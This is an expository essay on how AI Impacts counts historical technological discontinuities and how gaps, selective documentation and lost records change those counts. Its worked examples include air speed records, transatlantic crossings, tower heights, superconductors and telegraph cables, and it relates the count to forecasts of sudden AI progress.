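# Gaps in historical performance records and their effect on estimates of how often technology jumps

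## How are sudden jumps in past technology counted?

Most measures of technological performance improve gradually. The longest bridge gets somewhat longer and the fastest Atlantic crossing gets somewhat faster, so a line drawn through past records roughly predicts the next one. Occasionally, a development lands far above that line. Researchers call this a discontinuity, or a jump, and measure its size by how many years earlier the progress arrived than the past trend would suggest. Much of the evidence on how often this happens comes from historical cases collected between 2015 and 2019 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence (AI).

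AI Impacts studies old bridges and telegraph cables because of a dispute about AI. Some people expect AI to reach human-level ability in small steps and others expect a leap, and each would require different preparations. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a leap would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, could depend on a single deployment, and would come as a surprise. Because nobody can look up the frequency of such leaps in advance, researchers start with how often technology jumps in general, then ask whether AI differs enough from technologies like bridges to change that estimate. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites the AI Impacts count to support its assumption that general AI capabilities will not leap ahead of the computation, data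 and research effort that go into them. Under that assumption, developers can test safeguards on each generation of systems and need not prepare now for arbitrarily capable ones. The count is imperfect evidence for this assumption because AI Impacts measures jumps against calendar time, and a burst of spending can produce such a jump without any jump relative to effort.

Whether AI will jump suddenly is still an open question. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls sudden, broad improvements in AI algorithms rare but does not rule them out, and it warns that extrapolating past trends is a poor way to forecast them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a related event, a self-sustaining speed-up in which AI systems improve AI while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed. This speed-up occurs in 49% of the simulated runs.

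### From a suggestion to a series

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a search that began with about ninety suggested inventions and trends. The suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, acquaintances, a cash bounty, and image searches for graphs with an abrupt rise. The team never examined, or never finished examining, around fifty further ideas.

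A researcher can't calculate anything from a suggestion such as "Eli Whitney's cotton gin" until someone picks a metric. Gins remove the seeds from raw cotton, and a better gin might be measured by the pounds cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, the price of cotton, or the number of injured workers. The team usually chose the metric while looking for data, and the choice depended largely on what they could find. AI Impacts remarks, half-jokingly, that a fully specified metric would also have to state how the information reaches the researcher, for instance through a source that turns up within a day of searching online, and this describes the procedure well. Many suggestions were dropped because nobody found figures for them, so the available records had shaped the sample before anyone calculated anything.

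The team also excluded metrics that would jump for uninteresting reasons. Some measured things nobody cares about, such as the team's example of the number of live fish in Times Square. Others were defined only to contain a jump, or were nearly the same as a metric already known to have jumped. For the remaining metrics, the team either used an existing dataset or searched until they thought they had most of what was readily available. They looked most carefully at the years just before an apparent jump, because whether it counts as a jump depends on the rate of progress in those years.

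The outcome is a trend, the path of one performance measure over time. If the measure tracks the best result so far, such as the longest bridge span, the trend is a record series, which changes only when someone breaks the record.

### The calculation

The researchers judge a data point against a previous rate, which is the average yearly progress between the preceding data point and some earlier one. The earlier one need not be the start of the series. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed, the rate for a point in 1992 might be measured from 1967 only. They divide the progress between the two end points by the years between them, rather than fitting a line through all the points. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but any error in either end point directly affects the rate.

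Write ΔX for the progress since the last data point, r for the previous rate, and Δt for the gap, meaning the years that passed between the two points. The size of the discontinuity, D, is then:

D = ΔX / r − Δt

In an example from AI Impacts, progress had been running at two units a year, and the last data point, from five years ago, was 600 units. A new development then reaches 800 units. At the earlier rate, that gain of 800 − 600 = 200 units would have taken 200 / 2 = 100 years. Five years passed, so the size of the jump, D, is 100 − 5 = 95 years.

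Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives a real example of a discontinuity. Between 1826 and 1929, the record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 to 564 metres, or about 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. At the earlier rate, a 500-metre increase would have taken about 132 years. Subtracting the two years since 1929 leaves a discontinuity of at least 130 years.

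The final subtraction can determine whether a gain counts as a discontinuity. Suppose the 600-unit measure had not changed for a century and then gained its 200 units at once. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so D = 100 − 100 = 0, and AI Impacts would count no discontinuity. If the same gain had come after only five years without progress, D would be 100 − 5 = 95, a 95-year discontinuity.

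Small changes in r can also move a case across a threshold. If the previous rate in the worked example were 1.9 units a year instead of 2, the jump would equal just over 100 years of progress, which would put it in a higher size class. If r is zero, the formula has no finite answer. For example, the first scooter of a new brand takes the number of such scooters from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure. AI Impacts excludes such first steps and counts only jumps in progress that was already under way.

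Many technologies improve by a percentage each year. For these, the same formula uses logarithms, so ΔX is the logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old, and r is the yearly growth on the same scale. If the 600-unit measure had been growing by a third of one percent a year (two units, at that level), it would have needed about 86 years to reach 800, and D would be about 81 instead of 95. The researchers treat a trend as linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else. They count curves that do not bend upward as linear, and ambiguous ones usually as exponential. They do not treat a single jump as the start of a faster period, but after two in a row they start a new trend.

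Assuming a linear or an exponential trend can greatly change the estimated size of a jump. Korzekwa gives the example of the steamships that carried passengers across the Atlantic before the aeroplane. At the time of the first flights, nobody could have told from the records whether ships were improving linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear, which meant ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster at the time who assumed exponential growth would have been wrong by far less.

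A count of past jumps can describe how progress went, using everything known today, or it can test how well people would have predicted progress at the time. The calculation is usually the same for both, but it differs where modern researchers have data that no one person had then, because the records sat in different countries or a government kept them secret. AI Impacts mostly does the first. Korzekwa argues that this makes technologies easier to compare and spares the team from guessing what a forecaster in, say, 1944 would have said about explosives. As a result, the count measures jumps against the records available today, which may contain more or less than people knew at the time.

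### Sizes and the test of robustness

A jump counts as a discontinuity only if it is at least 10 years in size. Discontinuities of 10 to 100 years are moderate, and those of at least 100 years are large.

The formula gives a number even for a few scattered points that hardly form a trend, so a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from a well-established trend. The team called those that were "robust". *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that when a series is noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent, it is not surprising for a point to miss the best-guess line, and that the more ambiguous the trend, the larger a jump must be to stand out.

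This filter is sensible but subjective, as the team acknowledges. Its results also depend on the quality of the records. A real jump that would tend to pass the test in a decade with yearly figures will tend to fail it in a poorly documented century.

### What happens when the sources are vague

Historical sources often give imprecise values or dates, so the team adopted conventions for handling them. For each date, they record the best value they know of, which may fall short of the best that existed. If a source gives a range, they use the bottom of it. For example, they record a measurement of 10 to 12 units in 1909 as 10, though they may add a note if 12 seems likely and would affect the next point. If they know only that an advance came between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015.

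Each of these rules is cautious about the point it applies to, but it can exaggerate the jump at the next point. In an invented example, a measure stood at 8 units in 1899, 10 to 12 in 1909 and 15 in 1919. If 10 is entered for 1909, the previous rate is 0.2 units a year and the new progress is 5 units, so D = 25 − 10 = 15 years, a moderate discontinuity. If 12 is entered, the previous rate is 0.4 and the new progress is 3 units, so D = 7.5 − 10 = −2.5 years, which puts the 1919 value slightly behind the trend. Dating a record late also raises D for the next one, because it spreads the earlier progress over more years, which lowers r, and shortens the gap before the next record, so the formula subtracts less.

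The team does not judge whether a point is a jump if it has fewer than two earlier points, because there is no previous rate to compare it with. They also make no judgment when a value is too ambiguous, or when they suspect that earlier records are missing, since an apparent jump would then be uninformative. These points can still help establish the trend for later ones. But the first entries in a series, often its oldest and sparsest part, cannot add to the count of jumps, whatever happened in those years.

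Occasionally, a related record can make up for an incomplete one. AI Impacts has no full history of the world's largest ships, but the world's largest ship is always at least as large as the Royal Navy's largest. The two were almost the same size shortly before the steamship *Great Eastern* appeared, so the world trend cannot have been much steeper than the naval one. AI Impacts therefore rates the *Great Eastern* as very likely a jump.

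### The count

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. The team found 88 discontinuities in these trends, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both.

| Size of discontinuity | All | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (10 to 100 years) | 49 | 6 | 43 |
| Large (at least 100 years) | 39 | 14 | 25 |
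| Total | 88 | 20 | 68 |

More than three quarters of the discontinuities fail the robustness test, including 25 of the 39 large ones. In those 25 cases, the formula returned a century or more of extra progress, but a researcher looking at the trend did not see a clear departure from it.

One event can cause discontinuities in several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, raised the speed records for both passengers and military payloads. The 88 discontinuities came from 63 distinct events. Ten of these produced a large robust discontinuity in at least one trend, another five produced moderate robust ones, and the other 48 produced only discontinuities that were not robust. Grace considers the number of events more informative than the number of discontinuities, because anyone can add discontinuities by defining more similar trends. She expects many details to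 be wrong, but would be surprised if the list of robust events gained or lost more than three entries. Her confidence applies only to the trends the team examined, not to those for which it found no data.

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its results don't give the frequency of jumps in technology at large. It offers them as at most a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends, and publishes rates per trend, per year and per data point with the same warning. Nuño Sempere tried to reduce this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies that he regarded as roughly a random draw. He estimated that between 4 and 12 of them (8% to 24%) had seen a "big" discontinuity. These percentages aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' rates, because Sempere assessed whole technologies and AI Impacts assessed single measured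 trends.

The bound is also loose because AI Impacts followed some trends only for limited periods, and it notes that these may have contained more discontinuities than it found. Calling the count an "upper bound" accounts for the choice of jumpy trends, which raises the count, but not for jumps missing from surviving sources, which lower it.

### How a record falls short

Incomplete records can make the count of jumps too high or too low. They can create a false jump, where the data show a discontinuity although progress was gradual. They can also cause a missed jump, where a real discontinuity is absent from the data or can't be distinguished from gradual progress. The records fall short in three main ways.

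Documentation bias is the distortion that arises when people record some kinds of performance more often than others. A family photo album is biased in the same way. It shows many weddings and birthdays but few ordinary days, so a stranger who used it to estimate how often the family ate cake would guess far too high.

Survivorship bias arises because failed, abandoned or lost technologies are missing from the record. In the same way, people who admire how solidly their great-grandparents' generation built furniture see only the pieces that lasted, because the ones that broke were discarded decades ago.

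Sparse sampling means having few or irregularly spaced data points for a period. For example, if parents mark a child's height on a door frame at age six and again at ten, and the marks are 25 centimetres apart, the marks don't show whether the child grew steadily or shot up in a single summer.

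## Which kinds of performance get written down?

A kind of performance usually has a long record because it carried prestige, competitors wanted a prize or title for it, or an official body certified the results. Where none of these applied, there are often few or no figures.

The early record of Atlantic crossings depends on prestige. AI Impacts' study of the fastest passenger crossings starts looking for jumps with Columbus, because his voyages are the first with fairly detailed descriptions. From then until 1841, the fastest crossings the team knows of come from a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages. Only three of these voyages set records, and they were so much faster than the rest that the team suspected errors or unusual ships. Because it had no data for other types of ship, the team measured no jumps in that period.

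The record of Atlantic crossings does show a jump at the start. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, was much faster than his first, and the formula converts the difference into 1,465 years of progress. AI Impacts attributes the jump to chance, the crew's experience, and Columbus reaching America intentionally the second time. If earlier sailors had recorded more crossings, his slow first voyage might never have held the record, and there might be no jump.

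Competition produces much denser records. All of AI Impacts' Atlantic figures from 1841 to 1909 come from the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the fastest regular crossing. Shipping companies wanted the title, so people kept track of who held it, and the team considers these figures probably accurate and fairly complete. They cover only passenger steamships, though, and the team can't rule out that another type of ship was faster. Aviation had similar contests. At Reims in August 1909, pilots broke the air speed record three times in six days.

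Official bodies add rules about what counts as a record. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) certifies world records in aviation. According to the National Aeronautic Association's *Record Attempt Kit Speed Over a Recognized Course* (2025), the association is the only body that can certify such records in the United States, and every official attempt must follow the FAI's Sporting Code. Certification makes the figures more trustworthy, but it excludes any performance outside the rules, however good. The first official air speed record, set in France in November 1906, was about 26 mph, although Wilbur Wright had flown at almost 38 mph in Ohio two years earlier.

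The rules can also change after the fact. In September 1963, Craig Breedlove drove the jet-powered *Spirit of America* at 407 mph. The land speed authorities at first treated this as unofficial, according to AI Impacts, because the car had only three wheels and its engine did not drive them. In December 1964, the governing bodies for car and motorcycle sport agreed to accept any vehicle that ran on wheels, and no wheel-driven car has held the record since. The record had been rising by 1.8 mph a year, then rose at a rate of 164 mph a year through 1965. When AI Impacts divides the series into several straight trends, it finds four jumps of 12 to 25 years, all by jet-powered vehicles that the old rule would have kept out of the official series.

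### The air speed record

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and finds a single discontinuity. On 10 March 1956, the test pilot Peter Twiss flew the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, at 1,132 mph. The previous record, from August 1955, was 822 mph. Since the Wright brothers' first flight, the record had risen by about 16 mph a year (15.8, more precisely), so the size of the jump is:

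D = 310 / 15.8 − 0.6 ≈ 19 years

AI Impacts took only the official speeds from an online list it had not verified. It understands these to be the highest speeds reached by any crewed aircraft able to take off under its own power.

Many faster flights are missing from the official list, some because they were military secrets. On 2 October 1941, when the official record was 469 mph, the German pilot Heini Dittmar flew a rocket-powered Messerschmitt Me 163 at 624 mph. In July 1944, he reached 702 mph in a later version, apparently in a dive. The official record did not pass 624 mph until August 1947, or 702 mph until July 1953.

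Other flights are missing because a larger aircraft carried the plane up and released it. The Bell X-1 and the Douglas D-558-II Skyrocket, both American rocket aircraft, were launched this way. Chuck Yeager flew the X-1 at 670 mph in October 1947 and at 891 mph the following month, both times in secret. According to NASA, Scott Crossfield flew the Skyrocket at 1,291 mph at 62,000 feet on 20 November 1953. NASA's *50th Anniversary of First Mach 2 Flight Recalled* (2003) says this flight made him the fastest man alive. The official air speed record that day was 755 mph.

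Two FAI requirements would explain these omissions. The first puts aircraft launched from a carrier aircraft in a separate category. Air & Space Magazine's *Who holds the altitude record for an airplane?* gives the example of the X-15, a rocket aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried aloft. It reached 314,688 feet in 1962, but the official record belongs to a Soviet jet that reached 123,523 feet in 1977. The second requirement, given in Smithsonian Magazine's version of the same article, is that an official observer must be present at the attempt, which effectively rules out secret tests in wartime. Both rules are described for altitude records, and the exact wording for speed records in the 1940s and 1950s may have differed.

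Adding only the wartime flights leaves the 1956 jump at 19 years, because they were all slower than 822 mph and the previous rate depends only on the first and last records before the jump. Adding the air-launched aircraft removes the jump, because Crossfield had flown 159 mph faster than Twiss more than two years earlier, so the Fairey Delta 2 no longer sets a record.

A smaller jump then appears in 1953. The record before Crossfield's flight becomes Yeager's 891 mph from November 1947, and the previous rate becomes 20.1 mph a year:

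D = 400 / 20.1 − 6.0 ≈ 14 years

| Flights counted | Old record | New record | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official only | 822 mph, August 1955 | 1,132 mph, March 1956 | 19 years |
| Official and wartime | 822 mph, August 1955 | 1,132 mph, March 1956 | 19 years |
| Official, wartime and air-launched | 891 mph, November 1947 | 1,291 mph, November 1953 | 14 years |

The 14-year figure is fragile because the longer list still has no rocket flights between November 1947 and November 1953, although the Skyrocket had been flying since February 1948. A single flight at 1,100 mph in mid-1951 would split the gain into steps of about 7 and 6 years, neither of which would count as a discontinuity. Under AI Impacts' own conventions, suspecting that earlier records are missing is a reason to make no judgment.

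Other choices also affect which flights count as jumps. Dittmar's 1941 flight comes to 9.4 years, just below the threshold, but rounding the dates to whole calendar years raises it to 10. If his 1944 dive doesn't count, Yeager's second flight becomes a jump of more than 14 years.

Including air-launched aircraft therefore moves the jump, probably shrinks it, and may eliminate it. The Fairey Delta 2 was the first official record holder to beat Yeager's 1947 speed, so part of its 310 mph gain had already been achieved outside the official list. The same omission accounts for part of the acceleration that AI Impacts finds at this point, from 16 to 129 mph a year. With air-launched aircraft included, the record was already rising by 66 mph a year between 1947 and 1953.

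The official series is still the right one for someone who only cares about aircraft that can use a runway, and the 19-year jump remains. But the jump is dated to a successful record attempt. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, Twiss first flew the aircraft in October 1954, ten months before the record he later beat was set.

### The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic

Aircraft could enter the Atlantic speed record only once they could cross the ocean. John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop crossing in June 1919, in a modified bomber, averaging 106 knots (122 mph), around four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts' case study measures the jump at 351 years of progress, less than the about 500 years in Korzekwa's example.

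By 1919, aircraft had been getting faster for sixteen years. Grace points out that the Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 mph, roughly the average speed of the record liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first aircraft flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing required about 1,600 miles. By the time an aircraft had that range, it was four times as fast as the Wright Flyer, and the whole gain entered the Atlantic record at once.

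The official air speed records show the same progress in small steps. They reached 127 mph in September 1913, slightly above Alcock and Brown's average, without a discontinuity. Atlantic crossing times don't show this gradual improvement because no aircraft made the crossing until 1919.

The timing also depended on a competition. The *Daily Mail*, a British newspaper, had offered a large cash prize for a flight across the Atlantic within 72 hours, then suspended the contest during the First World War. Several teams prepared to fly as soon as the war ended. An American flying boat crossed in May 1919, a few weeks before Alcock and Brown, but it made six stops and took 23 days, much longer than a liner took.

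The jump in transatlantic crossing speed was real, even though the aircraft behind it had improved gradually. Crossing the Atlantic at 100 knots first became possible in 1919. Unlike the 1956 air speed jump, this one does not depend on an official's decision about what to include.

Intercontinental missiles are a similar case. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Rockets could therefore improve for years without affecting the record for carrying a weapon across the ocean. When a Soviet missile achieved the necessary range in 1957, it produced a jump of about 500 years. Grace argues that someone who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this, because those speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and would eventually be high enough for intercontinental range.

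This matters for the overall count because four of the ten events with large robust discontinuities came from the three trends for speed across the Atlantic. The other two of those four were telegraph cables, which also had to span the whole ocean before they could carry a message.

### What patents and engine reports leave out

For many older technologies, nobody kept a list of performance records, so historians use documents written for other reasons. Patents are an obvious choice because governments dated and kept them.

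Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, measured how many innovations patent records miss. She used the catalogues of the 1851 Crystal Palace exhibition in London, which listed innovations whether or not they were patented. Of the 6,377 British exhibits, 11% were patented, as were 15% of the 550 American exhibits. A history based on patents would therefore miss 89% of the British exhibits, a figure Moser (2012) also reports in *Innovation without Patents*.

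The unpatented exhibits included important ones. International juries gave awards for novelty and usefulness, and only 16% of the British winners had a patent.

The industry made a larger difference. Among British exhibits, 30% of manufacturing machines had a patent, compared with 5% of chemicals. Competitors could take a machine apart and copy it, so its inventor needed legal protection. Isaac Singer, for example, figured out a rival's sewing machine in 11 days. In 1851, competitors could rarely work out how a dye was made, so its inventor could keep the method secret instead.

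Patenting habits also changed over time, which makes jumps especially hard to identify. None of the American chemical exhibits in 1851 had a patent, but 16% did at the Chicago fair of 1893 and 18% at San Francisco in 1915. Moser attributes the change to better chemical analysis, which made secrets harder to keep, especially after the periodic table was published in 1869. A graph of chemical patents could therefore rise steeply even if chemists were inventing at a constant rate.

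The exhibition is a selective source because inventors who relied on secrecy had a reason to stay away. If many did, the true patenting rates were even lower. The 15% for American exhibitors may also be too high because Moser searched patent records by name and accepted a related patent even if it covered a different innovation. The catalogues contain no series of performance figures, so they can be used to estimate how many innovations patents miss, but not how many of those were jumps.

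Some industries organised their own record-keeping. Mines in Cornwall, in south-west England, needed steam engines to pump out water, and coal was expensive because it had to come by sea from Wales. Nuvolari's *Data for engineering design* describes how mine investors began in 1811 to sponsor *Lean's Engine Reporter*, a monthly publication that compared the pumping engines at work in the county. Joel Lean, a respected mine engineer, compiled it, and his family continued it until 1904. Its main measure was "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot per bushel of coal.

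Both investors and engineers had reasons to take part. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they benefited when any engine in the district improved. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, and a good published result helped an engineer get the next job.

Before 1811, people mostly measured duty when money was at stake. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine*, from 1844, explains that the payments to Boulton and Watt, who held the patent on James Watt's engine, depended on how each engine compared with a standard. The standard was a duty of about 7 million, which was the performance of older engines without the engineer John Smeaton's improvements. Those improvements had raised duty by 40 to 50%. Watt's engines averaged 17 to 20 million. The upper figure is almost three times the standard, but the range is only about 1.6 to 2 times what Smeaton's improvements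 would give. Leaving the best earlier engines out of the comparison made Watt's look like a bigger advance.

The scattered early measurements are also hard to compare. Pole's treatise gives an average of 19.6 million for 17 engines in 1793, and a considerably lower average for 23 engines in 1798, when a committee was settling a dispute about their performance. The engines may have deteriorated, or the second group may have included worse ones.

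The *Reporter* covered only pumping engines in Cornwall. People suggested similar reports for the engines in England's textile districts, but these never appeared. The nearest equivalent was an association of steam users in Manchester, founded in 1855. Only a small portion of steam users joined, and the association identified firms by number unless they agreed to be named. Even for Cornwall, Nuvolari doesn't count the engines whose owners never took part or stopped reporting. If these engines tended to perform poorly, the published averages are too high.

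Cornish engineers kept inventing after 1812, but patent records barely show it. They took out 12 of Britain's 128 steam-engine patents up to 1812 (9.4%), but only 9 of the 1,007 between 1813 and 1852 (0.9%), when they were developing the most fuel-efficient steam engines of the time. Nuvolari argues that they patented less because they had come to prefer sharing their designs.

He also argues that the *Reporter* itself sped up progress, because engineers could see which designs worked best. His graph of duty starts to climb steadily soon after publication began. It uses seven dated measurements between 1769 and 1792 and regular figures from 1811, but has no data for the almost twenty years just before the acceleration. The acceleration may well be real, but the gap makes it hard to tell how sudden it was, or how much of it had started before anyone was publishing results.

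### Are well-documented measures jumpier?

A famous measure has a longer history in which jumps can be found, but its records are also closer together, so a gap between them is less likely to be mistaken for a jump. The AI Impacts data show signs of both effects.

The team sorted its 38 trends by what they measured. It used "product feature" for a characteristic of a usable object that is good to have but is far from the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. In the figures that AI Impacts reports, these trends have far more discontinuities than the rest:

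| | Product features | All other trends |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trends | 16 | 22 |
| Trends with a discontinuity | 13 | 7 |
| Discontinuities | 73 | 15 |
| Discontinuities per trend | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| Large discontinuities per trend | 2.0 | 0.3 |

However, some closely watched measures are smooth. Neither the ratings of chess programs nor the energy of particle accelerators had a discontinuity of more than ten years. Almost seven decades of Blue Riband competition had only one discontinuity, in 1884, when the steamship *Oregon* was 10 years ahead of the trend. Aircraft later produced five in the same record between 1919 and 1974.

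Better documentation could explain why product features have so many jumps. Large, impressive objects attract attention, and their dimensions are easy to record and to look up centuries later. A long series gives researchers many chances to find a jump, and measuring the same objects in several ways gives them more. AI Impacts tracked the height of structures in four overlapping trends, each with five to eight discontinuities. The two naval ship-size trends had 17 in total. If all the height trends count as product features, structure heights and ship sizes account for at least half of the 73 discontinuities in that category.

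The number of trends affected partly fits this explanation. Product features were about two and a half times as likely as other trends to have any discontinuity (13 out of 16, compared with 7 out of 22), but they had almost seven times as many discontinuities per trend. Much of the difference therefore comes from repeated jumps within the same series, as one would expect if some series were longer or more detailed. But repeated jumps don't explain why a larger share of product features had at least one.

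How directly people were trying to improve the measure may also matter. When many rivals compete for the same record, each tends to beat the last by a little. When a measure is only a side effect of other goals, it can stay well below what is technically possible until someone has an unusual reason to raise it. In the First World War, the German army built the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away. Its shells reached an altitude of 42,300 metres, a jump of 227 years. The gun carried a small payload and could hit only city-sized targets, and Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the jump in altitude was real but came from a change in what someone wanted.

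Atlantic flights offer some further support. Airlines seem to have cared less about crossing records than steamship companies had. An airliner set the record for the fastest subsonic crossing in 1979, but the aircraft dated from 1965, and the captain's account suggests he attempted the record without much planning. The record could therefore have come years earlier. AI Impacts treats the contrast with the Blue Riband years as weak evidence that measures that get less attention are more likely to jump, and Grace lists the effect of direct effort as an open question.

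We can't use the Blue Riband to separate the two explanations. The companies that competed for it improved their ships in small steps, which would have meant fewer real jumps, and the competition also ensured that people recorded those steps, which would have meant fewer false ones. A better test would use measures that people recorded regularly even though nobody was competing over them.

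## What happens to the count when abandoned technologies drop out of the record?

When people give up on a technology, they usually stop collecting figures on it, and its machines and papers tend to disappear too. This affects a count of jumps in three ways. If a record-holding device disappears, the next surviving device seems to have advanced further than it did. If failed attempts disappear, nobody can tell how many tries a success took. And if a technology stagnated and nobody compiled its figures, the count covers too few trends, and typical progress looks faster than it was.

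### Lost predecessors

Suppose a measure has risen by two units a year for a century, from 400 to 600. Eight years later one workshop reaches 632, and eight years after that another reaches 664. Neither result is a discontinuity, because the first is 8 years ahead of the trend and the second about 7. But if no trace of the 632-unit machine survives, the later workshop seems to have gained 64 units in 16 years:

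D = 64 / 2 − 16 = 16 years

When a record is missing from the middle of a series, its lead over the trend is roughly added to the next record's, so two small advances can look like one moderate discontinuity. AI Impacts suspects that two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each look more than a thousand years ahead of their time because earlier machines are unknown.

Building heights allow a comparison because AI Impacts tracked trends for both the tallest freestanding structure ever built and the tallest still standing. A building that collapses stays in the first trend but drops out of the second. In 1311, Lincoln Cathedral became the first structure taller than the tallest pyramid. After its spire fell in 1548, builders could set a new standing record without matching the cathedral's original height.

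| Structure | Jump in "tallest ever" | Jump in "tallest standing" |
|---|---|---|
| Beauvais Cathedral, 1569 | None (not a record) | Over 100 years |
| St Nikolai, Hamburg, 1874 | None (not a record) | Over 100 years |
| Rouen Cathedral, 1876 | None (not a record) | Over 100 years |
| Washington Monument, 1884 | Over 100 years | None of note |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | About 10,000 years | 54 years |

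Leaving out fallen buildings adds three large discontinuities, removes one, and reduces the Eiffel Tower's from large to moderate. The height of the tallest standing building is a valid measure, but anyone who mistook it for the full history would credit three cathedrals with leaps of a century or more of progress, to heights that builders had already passed.

Unlike lost buildings, most lost ancient machines are unknown to us, and a single find can change the history of a technology. In 1901, divers exploring a shipwreck off the Greek island of Antikythera brought up corroded lumps of bronze, which turned out to be the remains of a geared calculator from the second or first century BC. Its gears, thirty of which survive, drove pointers that showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. Until researchers worked this out in the second half of the twentieth century, the earliest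 known machines with gearing this complex were the astronomical clocks of fourteenth-century Europe, so complex gearing seemed to have begun with them.

A graph of the most complex geared machine known in each period would therefore have shown a steep rise in the fourteenth century. Adding the Antikythera mechanism moves the rise back by more than a thousand years, but we still can't tell whether there was a jump in antiquity. A thirty-gear calculator is unlikely to have been a first attempt. Cicero describes a device by Archimedes, who lived in the third century BC, that reproduced the motions of the Sun, Moon and planets. If the Antikythera mechanism had predecessors like this, progress may have been gradual and the evidence lost. Without earlier measurements, we couldn't judge under AI Impacts' rules whether the mechanism was a jump.

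The Antikythera mechanism's predecessors probably disappeared because bronze was valuable. Once a device broke or fell out of use, its owner could melt it down to make something else. The mechanism escaped this because it was at the bottom of the sea, where many of the surviving large Greek bronze statues were also found. The number of surviving bronze machines is therefore very weak evidence of how many existed.

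Sometimes a machine's performance is still known after the machine is gone. According to Grace, the German army apparently dismantled its Paris Guns after the First World War and never handed over a complete one, though the Treaty of Versailles required it to. But people in Paris had seen the shells land, and observers knew roughly where the gun stood, so its approximate range was known. Since a shell's altitude depends closely on its range, the 227-year jump in altitude is probably reliable.

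### Superconductors that better ones eclipsed

A record can also be forgotten within weeks if a much better one follows it. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* covers the highest such temperature known for any material, starting at about 4 kelvin (4 degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. By 1986 it had reached only 35 K, an average rise of 0.41 K a year.

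The series has four discontinuities. Niobium nitride was 14 years ahead of the trend in 1941. The other three were copper-based ceramics called cuprates. A lanthanum compound reached 35 K in 1986, a jump of 26 years, and an yttrium compound reached 93 K in 1987:

D = (93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

Later in 1987, a bismuth compound reached 105 K, adding another 10 years of progress. The yttrium compound is one of the ten events in the study that produced a large robust discontinuity.

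Grace wonders why chemists found the least impressive of these cuprates first. She guesses that there were many unimpressive ones, and that a material becomes famous only if someone discovers it before a more exciting one. If so, whichever modest cuprate came first would now be the famous one, and the progression from good to better is partly an illusion. Her guess fits at least one later discovery, a neodymium-based cuprate found in 1989 that superconducts only up to about 24 K and that few people outside the field have heard of.

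That material's obscurity doesn't affect the count, because a material found after a better one can't set a record. The count is affected only when people forget a result that once held the record, and this seems to have happened between the two famous cuprates. In January 1987, a few weeks before the report of superconductivity at 93 K, Paul Chu's group at the University of Houston reported it at 52.5 K in a lanthanum compound under high pressure. The 140-year figure omits this result, since it compares the yttrium compound with 35 K. With the result included, the same method gives two jumps of about 41 and 63 years. Both are moderate, so the number of events with a large robust discontinuity would fall from ten to nine.

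AI Impacts defines the measure as the highest temperature at which any material is known to superconduct, and its extended graph includes hydrogen sulphide, which needs enormous pressure. The omitted material therefore seems to belong in the record, though there is a reasonable case for leaving it out because a material that works only under pressure is less useful. The omission may come from the team's source, a figure in the University of Cambridge's online teaching materials, although the team checked most of the data elsewhere. A figure made for students is likely to show the materials that mattered most afterwards, and could easily omit a record that lasted a few weeks.

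Forgetting the 35 K compound would have the opposite effect. The previous record was 23 K, set in 1973, which gives an earlier rate of progress of about 0.31 K a year. Measured from that record, the yttrium compound would be about 214 years ahead of the trend. The series would have one fewer moderate discontinuity, and its large one would grow by half.

### Failed attempts

A record series contains only successes, so losing the failures changes what a researcher can conclude from the jumps, but not the size of any jump. The transatlantic telegraph cables are a good example because their failures are unusually well known. The cable of 1858 was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of short messages, and the cable of 1866 was 1,335 years ahead. According to Grace, the American businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led five attempts. In 1865, the cable broke after the ship had laid more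 than a thousand miles of it, and the end sank.

Counting only the two working cables gives two projects and two enormous jumps, but three of the five attempts achieved nothing measurable. AI Impacts' estimate that 1.4% of new data points are large robust discontinuities also leaves out such failures, because each data point is a result that someone achieved. If there were four failed attempts for every success on average, only about 0.3% of attempts would have produced such a jump. The number of jumps per year would stay the same, because the same jumps would have happened in the same years. The missing failures therefore matter most for judging whether a particular project will succeed, and least for estimating how many jumps to expect in a decade.

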